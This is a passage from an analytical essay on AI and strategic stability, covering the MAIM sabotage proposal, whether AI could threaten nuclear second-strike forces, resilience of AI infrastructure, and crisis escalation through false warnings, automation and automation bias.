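Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to prevent a race. The threat would force the racing state to spend money on protection, push it towards less dangerous research methods and slow it down. If it ignored repeated warnings, others would know how determined it was. These may be real benefits, but they come mostly from obstructing a rival and do not show that the rival would be deterred. Hendrycks and Khoja also think no state would keep racing regardless of the consequences if it faced such a response. The case for deterrence depends on that judgement, and the high value they place on superintelligence makes it harder to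 accept.

### Finishing first, or firing too soon

The threat of sabotage could also make a leading state hurry. Mazarr argues that a state able to reach superintelligence before an attack could then prevent the attack, making the threat useless when it mattered most. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the projections of months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and add that states could agree on earlier red lines if the gap proved shorter.

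A rival's options depend on how much time remains before superintelligence once it has noticed the recursion and decided what to do. Suppose it takes two months to recognise a recursion and another to prepare an attack. If superintelligence takes a year, the rival has nine months left to escalate gradually. If it takes four months, the rival has one, and would have to skip the lower stages of escalation or start before it was sure. A leading state that understood this would have a reason to hide the first two months of work, so the threat of attack would make the warning signs harder to see.

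Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think the most serious objection to MAIM arises from the fear of acting too late. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they did to Arnold, that the race itself is to blame, and add that MAIM would reduce the danger through agreed stages, communication and inspections.

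This answer works for the full proposal but less well for MAIM as a default condition, in which states would spy on each other and be able to sabotage each other's projects without the agreements meant to make this safe. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the unpredictability of training as an advantage because it gives attackers cover. But that unpredictability would also give developers a reason to suspect a foreign attack whenever an important training run failed. A government that had announced a policy of sabotage would be the obvious suspect, even if it had done nothing.

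Delaney gives the most explicit estimate of whether MAIM would work, taking China as the attacker and the United States as the leader. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power at about 70 per cent. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work.

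On the same numbers, there is a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. Not all of those cases would end in war, but for every three cases in which MAIM works as intended, there would be two in which China attacks and the confrontation continues. Delaney's figures are personal judgements with no data behind them, and a reader who thinks American leaders are less likely to back down than he does would get a worse ratio.

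### Deterrence or standing pre-emption?

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven features of nuclear deterrence, including clear warning, reliable attribution and a retaliatory force that survives attack, and find that MAIM has none of them in the same form. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test. They describe MAIM as pre-emption, comparable to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say that it depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. A developer that expects sabotage has less reason to start a project, even if it would never learn who was responsible.

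Their reply addresses much of the comparison, but they also concede that MAIM is not deterrence in the nuclear sense, in which a state threatens to respond to an attack. Under MAIM, a state would strike first because of what its rival was building. This would be prevention rather than pre-emption, since the rival might have no plan to attack anyone. Mazarr is right that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of mutual assured destruction.

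Schelling wanted both sides' weapons to be safe from attack, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires both sides' most valuable projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage. If either side began to protect its projects, the other would have to consider attacking before the defences were finished. An agreement not to fortify data centres might prevent this, but the states would have to keep it while each suspected the other of seeking a permanent advantage.

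MAIM avoids a problem that weakened nuclear threats, which was doubt that a government would be willing to carry them out. Sabotaging a dangerous project may make a government safer, so it has a reason to follow through. This makes the threat more believable, but also more dangerous, because the government has the same reason to act when it wrongly believes a project is dangerous.

MAIM is therefore best understood as a threat of preventive attack, meant to deter. In Debs and Monteiro's model, such a threat can keep the peace only if the work is visible and the attack would be effective. The Iranian comparison offers limited support, since the United States was acting against a much weaker country without nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers may well sabotage each other covertly, and this may slow some projects, but there is little reason to expect it to hold a determined rival back for long.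 Mazarr would rely on resilience instead, as would Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

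## Surviving a first strike: nuclear forces and AI infrastructure

Cold War governments put missiles in submarines and hardened silos so that no attacker could expect to destroy them all. Better software might undo this protection by helping an attacker find hidden weapons, disrupt the orders to fire them or shoot down the missiles that survive. Some strategists also want something like a secure second strike for AI, meaning that an attacker would find it hard to cripple a country's data centres or the economy that relies on them.

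### How sure an attacker would have to be

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI could end mutual vulnerability only by giving its owner either a first strike that disarms a nuclear rival or a nearly perfect defence. With anything less, the rival could still retaliate. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can win.

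The deterrence condition determines how confident an attacker must be before striking. Suppose that disarming a rival is worth 160 to the attacker and that retaliation by one surviving submarine would do 2,000 in damage. The attacker is then deterred if the chance of retaliation is above 160/2,160, or about 7 per cent, so it has to be about 93 per cent sure of destroying everything. Suppose also that it only has to destroy four submarines at sea. With an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each one, it has an 81 per cent chance of sinking all four, which is too low to justify a strike. At 99 per cent each, the chance is 96 per cent, which is high enough.

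The decision would therefore depend on the difference between 95 and 99 per cent, which no attacker could measure. This is why Fearon stresses the lack of real-world tests. Better simulations might help, but planners would have no real strikes to check them against.

The contrary case comes from Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He lists six things an attacker must do:

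- prevent launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land
- find and destroy the submarines
- find and destroy the mobile launchers
- destroy the silos
- shoot down the missiles that survive
- overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons

He thinks the obstacle has been cost rather than physics, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

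Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a surprise attack in peacetime, when most weapons are in known places. The attacker would need to locate a few submarines and hit everything else before the defender could respond. Missiles fired from the attacker's submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while the defender's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order retaliation. A defender could thwart such an attack by keeping more submarines at sea and more launchers on the move, but doing so constantly is expensive.

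### Finding launchers and submarines

China and Russia carry some of their missiles on trucks, which mostly stay in garrisons during peacetime. Once the trucks disperse, an attacker has to follow each one almost continuously. A truck driving at 40 km/h covers nearly 7 km in ten minutes, so if a missile takes that long to arrive, the truck may be well outside the blast. Pimpale expects large groups of radar satellites, with AI searching the images, to find most dispersed launchers, but he accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

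If a defender hides 100 launchers among 900 decoys, the attacker must either hit all 1,000 or work out which are real. Software that correctly recognised 98 per cent of the real launchers would still miss two. The RAND researcher Edward Geist, whom Fearon cites, argues that no computer could combine the sensor data well enough to make such a strike work. Fearon makes the more modest claim that the attacker could not reliably estimate its chance of success.

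Submarines are harder to find. According to Pimpale, radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites that measure depth with pulses of light could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Both methods give only brief sightings, so underwater drones would have to track the submarine from there, and they cannot yet operate well enough on their own. China is also working on the problem with a network of undersea sensors that, according to Singer in *China's Technology and Military*, "aims to turn the ocean transparent".

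If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. Enemy submarines could not follow them there, but satellites would have a much smaller area to search.

The Cold War offers a partial test of what happens when second-strike forces become vulnerable. Pimpale describes a secret American study from 1983, which found that under generous assumptions the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The US Navy could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time. The United States did not attack, which fits Fearon's view that few leaders would gamble on a disarming strike even if their chances improved. But this is only one case, and American leaders in 1983 could not count on missile defence to stop whatever survived.

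### Cutting off the orders

An attacker could also try to stop the defender from firing its weapons. The attacker would have to get into the command system, keep its access secret until the strike, and block every route by which an order might travel. Fearon expects the effects to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored communications.

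Defenders can separate command computers from outside networks more strictly, and use printed tables of random codes that only the sender and recipient hold. They cannot cut every connection, because some forces depend on radio. Separation also does not protect against an officer who takes a bribe or gives in to blackmail. Fearon says he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems if one existed.

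Pimpale also thinks attackers probably couldn't hack launch-on-warning systems outright, but might use software flaws to confuse the defender or delay its response. He cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI can find such flaws. A short delay could be enough for an attacker whose missiles arrive in ten minutes.

The risk depends on how each country organises its command. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites an assessment that Chinese nuclear orders would probably go straight from the central military leadership to the launch units. A short chain of command has fewer links to attack, but losing the leadership does more damage. A government that feared this loss could let units launch without orders, but this would make an unauthorised launch more likely.

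Fearon sees one calming effect of cyber intrusion. If both sides can get into each other's military networks, neither can be confident that its own complex operations will work. These doubts matter most to an attacker planning a disarming strike. The effect would disappear if one side could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling its rival's systems.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

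A state with good missile defences would not need to destroy every enemy weapon in a first strike, because it could intercept the few that survived. The United States is far from having such defences. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, it would stop about 96 per cent of them, but it would run out after 11 warheads. Its chance of stopping all 11 would be only 63 per cent, even if the attacker used no decoys.

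Pimpale thinks cheaper hardware could let a superpower afford thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the United States has already begun work on a much larger system, the "Golden Dome", which Donald Trump announced in January 2025.

Whether such a system makes sense depends on what strategists call the cost-exchange ratio. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side relying on missiles can outbuild the defences. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

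Decoys could largely cancel this out. If interceptors could not tell decoys from the warhead, stopping a missile that carried nine decoys would take ten interceptors, costing $1 million in total. At an assumed $10,000 per decoy, the missile and its decoys would cost $1.09 million, so the side with the missiles would be roughly level again without any AI advantage.

A state can also bypass missile defences. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones released near ports, and small nuclear devices smuggled into the rival's territory in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Such weapons preserve the ability to retaliate, but a bomb hidden in a foreign city is harder to control than a missile in a silo, and treaty inspectors could not count it. Fearon accepts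 that countermeasures may create new dangers.

### How long an AI lead would have to last

Even on Pimpale's own evidence, the claimed tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development account for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration for 21 to 22 per cent, and production for the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research, development and administration for nothing, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production to become about 70 to 80 per cent cheaper.

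Pimpale thinks components could also become much cheaper. A satellite's star tracker, which determines its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though the parts may cost only a few thousand. Such a large drop in price is plausible for instruments made in small numbers, but probably less so for fuel, rocket engines and launch sites.

Timing is a bigger problem for his argument. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to build a first-strike capability, and he puts the current American lead over China at seven months. If the capability took three years to build and the lead stayed the same, then within seven months China would match the AI that the United States started with, and it would have 29 months left to use that AI on countermeasures. Pimpale thinks the lead could grow, because better AI speeds up AI research and governments may stop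 researchers from taking secrets to rival laboratories. He also notes that progress would eventually depend on how quickly people could run physical experiments.

The attacker would have to decide whether to hide its programme during those years. Secrecy might allow a surprise attack, for instance by disguising orbital weapons as a data centre in space, but a single spy could expose the programme. If the attacker built openly, the rival might give in without a war, but it would also have time to respond.

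Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, also think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI (Rodriguez, 2026, summarizing an interview with them in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*). They add that even a small chance of AI undermining deterrence deserves attention, because one state could then become unrivalled in its ability to threaten and dominate others.

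Fearon's argument is more convincing than Pimpale's for large nuclear forces whose owners keep improving them. Many of the defender's countermeasures, such as tunnels and decoys, are simple, and the attacker needs every part of its plan to work. But Fearon's argument holds only if defenders respond in time, which he admits depends on politics and organisation. Pimpale's scenario is most plausible against a state with few submarines at sea, launchers in garrisons and leaders who do not notice the danger for several years.

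### What Chinese researchers fear

*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. The reporter, Chris Buckley, found fears among Chinese military researchers that AI would help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles more quickly. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing also thought the United States might cut its nuclear decision-making time to 90 seconds or less.

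These fears are older than today's AI. The Jamestown Foundation quotes Chinese analysts who argued in 2018 and 2019 that precise conventional weapons and better tracking could threaten China's nuclear forces. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng made a similar argument about AI in a 2018 Tsinghua University report, which Saalman describes in detail. They wrote that AI could cause trouble just by making a country's retaliation less credible, even if it didn't destroy the country's ability to retaliate. A government that feared losing its mobile launchers might have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

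Chen and Zhu suggested that defenders could attack the enemy's sensors, mislead its AI or deceive it about where their weapons were. They also warned that such measures could make rivals more afraid and lead to accidental escalation. A state whose satellite is attacked in a crisis, for example, might fear that its rival is blinding it to prepare for a first strike.

Some Chinese experts are more optimistic. The same Tsinghua report argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more reliable information about countries they distrust, and that stronger silos could preserve a second-strike capability. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgements.

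The studies are good evidence of what Chinese specialists believe, but weak evidence that American forces could find China's missiles. Saalman notes that Chinese academic work on the subject draws on Western writing, especially American, so a Chinese paper may be repeating an American claim rather than confirming it. The researchers also do not necessarily speak for China's leaders.

China is making its nuclear forces harder to destroy. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes continued work on three new silo fields and on other silos for older missiles. Stanciuc reports about 620 warheads, which many forecasters expect to reach about 1,000 by 2030, and about 320 silos in the northern deserts. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of these silos would need 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed. The silos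 are easy to find, so their protection comes from their number, much as in Schelling's missile example. Fear of AI may be one reason for the expansion, but Perry World House regards China's motives as uncertain.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also argues that technological progress and beliefs about it both affect the nuclear risks countries are willing to take. In the reciprocal-fear model, a government that overestimates how much it would lose by being struck first will be too ready to strike, however safe its missiles really are. Fearon likewise thinks fear in a severe crisis is a more likely cause of nuclear war than a planned disarming strike. A government that overrates its own software may also attempt an attack that cannot work.

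Either mistake is hard to correct. The United States cannot easily prove that it cannot find Chinese launchers. China could learn how well its concealment works by exchanging information with American analysts, but this would ruin the concealment. Building more forces is a cruder solution that helps whether the vulnerability is real or imagined, though it may give the other side a reason to build more too.

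### What a second strike could mean for AI

A data centre is much easier to find than a submarine, and its owner cannot use it to retaliate. A second strike for AI could therefore mean that the project survives an attack, that the country keeps functioning without it, or that the country punishes the attacker by other means. Nuclear strategists mostly meant retaliation, whereas recent proposals for AI put more weight on the first two.

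In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. Frelinger and Mueller adapt this idea in their AGI Rideout strategy for the United States, which would make the country's AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. They hope this would deter conflict and protect American progress in AI from disruption. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave leaders as many options as possible afterwards. It is not meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

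Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines mutual promises not to attack, better intelligence about rivals' AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and resilience, which he considers the most important element. To become resilient, a country would hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, strengthen buildings, defend them actively and keep spare capacity. It would also prepare the rest of society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents, for example by protecting infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and training people to carry on when systems partly fail.

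Developers can protect model weights cheaply by storing copies at several sites. If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of destroying any one site, independently of the others, keeping copies at ten sites instead of one cuts the chance of losing the weights from 50 per cent to about one in a thousand. But more copies give thieves more opportunities. If each copy has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, ten copies have an 18 per cent chance of at least one theft. Three copies might be a better compromise, with a 12.5 per cent chance of total loss in an attack and a 6 per cent yearly chance of theft. The chips needed to run the model are much harder to replace, so protecting them takes more money and time.

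Mazarr also wants a country to be able to retaliate with a wide range of tools, so that no attacker could expect to escape punishment. A state that lost its data centres could still respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or conventional forces. The threat to do so is fairly believable if the attack is by missile. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that threats to retaliate for limited or deniable attacks are much harder to make credible. Against covert sabotage, a country would have to rely mainly on backups and good security.

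Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic of mutual destruction because it makes striking first routine, whereas Cold War stability depended on neither side being able to disarm the other. He acknowledges that both superpowers experimented with first-strike weapons and plans for fighting a nuclear war, but says their leaders recognised that a large-scale nuclear attack would be futile.

MAIM nevertheless has more in common with Cold War practice than his description suggests. Nuclear stability also required each side to leave something valuable exposed, namely its cities. Like a city, a data centre is valuable and hard to move, which is an argument for leaving it exposed. But like a weapon, it may give its owner military power, which makes rivals want to destroy it first. The Cold War rules of leaving cities exposed and protecting weapons therefore don't settle whether states should protect data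 centres.

### Would a protected AI project calm a rival?

A protected AI project is less reassuring than Schelling's hidden submarine because the AI keeps improving. It might eventually help its owner build the satellites, drones and interceptors for a disarming strike against the other side's protected missiles.

Finished protection gives a rival less reason to attack, but the rival may decide to attack before it is finished. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival's project will do it 100 units of harm. An attack costs 10 and has a 70 per cent chance of stopping the project now, but only a 20 per cent chance once the rival has finished hardening it. If the government waits a year, it will know for certain whether the project is dangerous and can still act in time. Compared with never attacking, its choices are worth:

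| | Attack now | Wait a year, then attack only if the project is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The project stays exposed | 11 | 18 |
| The rival finishes hardening it within the year | 11 | 3 |

If the project stays exposed, the government does better to wait for evidence. If hardening is under way, the government does better to attack immediately, even though the project is probably harmless, because hardening has taken away the option of waiting for evidence before attacking.

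The result depends on how suspicious the government is when the work starts. With these figures, it attacks during construction only if it thinks the chance of danger is above about 17 per cent. At 10 per cent, attacking now is worth -3 and waiting is worth 1, so the rival can finish the work safely. Protection is therefore much less dangerous if a country builds it early, before others fear its AI.

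A government can also reduce its temptation to attack by becoming more resilient. If better defences and preparation cut its expected harm from 100 to 40, attacking now is worth -1.6 even at a 30 per cent suspicion. This supports the broader parts of both strategies, since a country that could cope with a rival's advanced AI would have less reason to destroy that AI. But preparations that calm one side may alarm the other. Missile defences and Rideout's weapons to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces could both look like part of a plan to disarm that rival. Stanciuc reports that China is already testing AI to help its missiles evade missile defences.

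Some kinds of protection would probably alarm rivals more than others. Backup copies and spare power supplies help a project recover without making it much more capable. Hidden data centres are more alarming, because a rival that discovers one will wonder how many others exist. Mazarr wants countries to conceal parts of their AI infrastructure and also to know more about each other's, but if both sides get better at hiding, each will know less about the other.

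Mazarr's call for continued investment raises a similar problem. He wants the United States to avoid falling behind, but also reports that American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there. To a Chinese observer, spending to preserve that lead may look much like an attempt to win. His answer again relies on his expectation of gradual progress. If he is right, countries should have time to protect their AI while suspicion is still low. If a sudden breakthrough comes first, a leading state that started hardening its data centres then would do so when its rivals were most likely to attack.

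## Speed, automation and escalation during a crisis

A government with years to study a rival's data centres can correct many of its mistakes, but in a crisis it may have only hours or minutes. Software may also do part of the watching, advising and responding. In Schelling's reciprocal-fear model, a government strikes first if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above a/b, where a is its loss from striking first and b is its loss from being struck.

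Software can make a crisis more dangerous by changing these payoffs so that striking first avoids more of the loss. It can also change what a government believes about its rival. Better information can correct a false belief but can't remove a real advantage in striking first. Both effects appear in the four routes to escalation that worry strategists most: less time to decide, false or manipulated warning, automated responses that trigger each other, and intrusions into systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

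### Less time to decide

Suppose a government puts the chance of an imminent attack at 2 per cent before it receives any alarm. Its main warning system detects 90 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the crises in which no attack is coming. A second system has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, but takes ten minutes longer. These invented figures give the following results:

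| Evidence | Chance that an attack is coming |
|---|---|
| The first system raises an alarm | 27% |
| The first raises an alarm and the second finds nothing | 4% |
| Both raise an alarm | 87% |

A government with vulnerable forces might have a threshold of 0.20, as in the earlier example where striking first cut its loss from 100 to 20. It will strike on the first alarm if it has to decide immediately, but if it can wait ten minutes for a second check, it will usually find that the alarm was false. When no attack is coming, it would wrongly strike in 5 per cent of crises without the second check and in 0.25 per cent with it. Speed in this example affects only the government's belief about whether an attack is coming, not the weapons or the rival's plans.

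The political scientist Michael Horowitz describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* how speed can also change governments' incentives. Armed forces want AI partly so that they can act before an opponent has time to respond. A government facing such forces may fear losing a conventional war, or its own leaders, before it can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. Waiting then looks riskier, so the government might adopt launch on warning or let commanders fire without a further order (pre-delegation). People under time pressure also rely more on intuition than on careful reasoning.

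Horowitz gives reasons to doubt that this effect would be large. Countries already plan for using nuclear weapons when they are losing a conventional war and have little time, so a fast defeat would not be entirely new to them. It also would not necessarily destroy their ability to retaliate, since a government with missile submarines at sea could lose a battle within hours and still have its nuclear deterrent. The danger is greater for a government whose nuclear forces depend on a few leaders and communication links that a fast attack could knock out.

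### False and manipulated warning

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. He later explained that a real attack would hardly have begun with only a handful of missiles. The system was designed to detect launches and did not take this into account.

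The Soviet system did not use machine learning, which would bring other difficulties. A developer would have to train a system to recognise nuclear attacks largely on simulated data, because there are no real ones to learn from, and any mistake in the simulation could make the system's warnings wrong. Two systems trained on the same simulation might also make the same errors, so a second alarm would add little evidence of an attack. In the example above, officials might think the second alarm had raised the chance of attack to 87 per cent when it was still near 27.

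Horowitz adds that an adversary or a third party might hack such a system or feed it false signals. An intruder could create an alarm or suppress one. If a government suspected that an intruder could hide an attack, the absence of an alarm would reassure it less. All of these effects work by changing what governments believe, but how much a false belief matters depends on the payoffs. Where both sides have secure second strikes, the threshold is close to 1, so even two false alarms should not be enough to start a war.

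*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a false intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source material, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report. Troops were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found out how the analyst had produced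 it.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the other published accounts repeat its story without independent confirmation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The newspaper Al Bayan, summarising an analysis in The National Interest, dates the incident to 26 September, which must be wrong because CNN published its story on 18 September.

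One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* went further, describing a near miss with World War III. Both descriptions may be too strong. Intelligence services made this kind of mistake long before they had chatbots, and it need not lead to war. In 1993 the United States wrongly believed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection found none, and the dispute stayed diplomatic. But the two governments had argued for weeks before that inspection, whereas in 2026 the boarding party was apparently about to leave.

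If the account is accurate, the chatbot gave American officers a false reason to do something that might have made China fear an attack, though it did not convince anyone that China was about to attack. The second use of AI may have made the error harder to notice by formatting the chatbot's guess as an ordinary intelligence report. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that officials told CNN the government has no single set of standards for checking such material and that the technology puts analysts under pressure to work faster.

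### Automated responses that trigger each other

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales. The fall stopped after an exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices then recovered most of their losses. Some strategists fear a military version, in which one side's drones or cyber defences respond to the other's faster than any officer could intervene, with no comparable mechanism to pause them.

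A pause for human review could shorten an exchange of automated responses, even if the reviewers miss some mistakes. Suppose each response has a 90 per cent chance of provoking another from the other side. One mistaken response then leads to an average of ten responses, including the first. If officers have time to review each response and stop half of them, the chance of provoking the next one falls to 45 per cent and the average falls to fewer than two.

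In this route, the machines may escalate without anyone comparing p with a/b, because the programmers made the decision when they wrote the rule. Each government's beliefs about the other matter again once it knows what the other has automated. A rival with unreliable automatic responses is more likely to attack by mistake, and in Schelling's model a high enough chance of that makes even a calm government strike first.

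Automation can also reduce the incentive to launch early. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. By most accounts, Horowitz writes, it would try to contact the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If nobody replied, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Leaders who trusted such a system would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, since retaliation would follow even if they were dead. However, a fault in the system might bring the country closer to launching by mistake.

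Uncrewed nuclear weapons involve a similar trade-off. A submarine without a crew might stay at sea for years, which would help a country with few submarines keep its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, but nobody on board could notice that something had gone wrong. The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded the country's bombers and land-based missiles, said he liked having "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

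Horowitz expects most armed forces to be similarly cautious, because they test their weapons strictly and leaders want to control any nuclear use. He thinks the temptation to automate depends on how safe a country feels. A government confident in its second-strike capability gains little from risky automation, while North Korea or Pakistan might gain more. Autocratic governments, which often distrust their own officers, may also see software as a way to centralise control. If he is right, the countries most likely to automate are those with the lowest thresholds for striking first, so their errors would be the most dangerous. His argument is weaker for cyber defences and conventional weapons, which armed forces have more reason to automate. An exchange between these systems could still draw in nuclear forces.

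### Entanglement

In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment examines warning and communication systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, a connection he calls entanglement. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles but can also help defences intercept conventional ones. In a conventional war, an enemy might attack the satellites so that its conventional missiles get through, and American leaders might conclude that it was preparing a nuclear strike.

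Cyber operations make this misunderstanding more likely. An intruder can use the same access to copy messages or to shut a network down, so a victim that finds malicious code in a command system may not know whether the intruder is spying or starting an attack. The intruder may not know that the network carries nuclear orders. Malicious code can also spread to systems its makers never meant to enter.

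Entanglement affects both sides of the reciprocal-fear condition. Suppose a government thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that its rival will strike, and its threshold is 60 per cent. It then finds an intrusion in its command network. A rival planning to strike would certainly have broken in, while a rival that was only spying would have done so half the time. The discovery therefore doubles the odds of a strike and raises its probability to about 26 per cent, which is still far below the threshold.

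But the intrusion may also be able to block orders to retaliate. If the government would lose much more by waiting than by acting while its communications still work, its threshold for striking might fall to 20 per cent. Its suspicion, which has risen from 15 to 26 per cent, would then be high enough for it to strike. Neither change would have been enough alone, because 26 per cent is below the old threshold and 15 per cent is below the new one.

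Sharing a system between nuclear and conventional forces can also protect it. A rival may hesitate to attack a satellite if doing so could provoke a nuclear response, but only if the rival knows what the satellite does. This protection gives a state some reason to keep its systems entangled. Horowitz generally doubts that losing a conventional war quickly would undermine nuclear deterrence, but he accepts that shared command systems complicate his case. A country can reduce the danger by separating its nuclear communications from the rest, but that costs money and may show an enemy which links matter most.

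### What players did with cyber weapons

The clearest evidence on how people react to such vulnerabilities comes from a wargame. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer studied how 580 players made decisions in a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Every group faced the same crisis, but the researchers varied whether a group learned of a cyber vulnerability in its own nuclear command, had a cyber exploit against the rival's, had both or had neither.

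Schneider and her colleagues asked whether uncertainty about a new technology would push players into striking first or make them hold back, and whether confidence in it would make them more aggressive. Players who feared for their own command systems showed no immediate urge to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively. The greater danger came from players' overconfidence in the exploits, which encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. To a lesser extent, vulnerability encouraged players to pre-delegate or automate their own nuclear response.

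These results fit the payoff side of the reciprocal-fear model better than the belief side. An exploit appears to cut the loss from striking first, and players acted as if it did. A vulnerability should also have lowered the threshold for a first strike, but players mostly responded by trying to make sure they could still retaliate. This is reassuring about deliberate nuclear attack but less so about accidents, because pre-delegation and automation both remove people who might catch a false alarm.

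The players made their decisions in groups, so there were far fewer independent decisions than players. They also had no real cities at risk, and real leaders might be more cautious with an exploit or more frightened by a vulnerability. But the experiment compares groups that faced the same basic crisis, which gives it an advantage over most historical cases, where many things differ at once.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

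People who work with an automated system that gives advice sometimes defer to it instead of using their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. In 2003, for instance, crews of Patriot air-defence missiles fired on friendly aircraft because they wrongly trusted the system that identified aircraft as friendly or hostile.

In an experiment that Horowitz cites, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task and had others work without one. Participants with the aid did worse. They missed events when the aid failed to prompt them, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were completely accurate. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision therefore offers less protection if that person rarely disagrees with the computer.

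In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report a much larger experiment on security decisions, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, not officers, and had no reason to fear that a mistake would lead to war. Even so, the pattern suggests that brief training could do harm if it gave people confidence without teaching them how the system fails.

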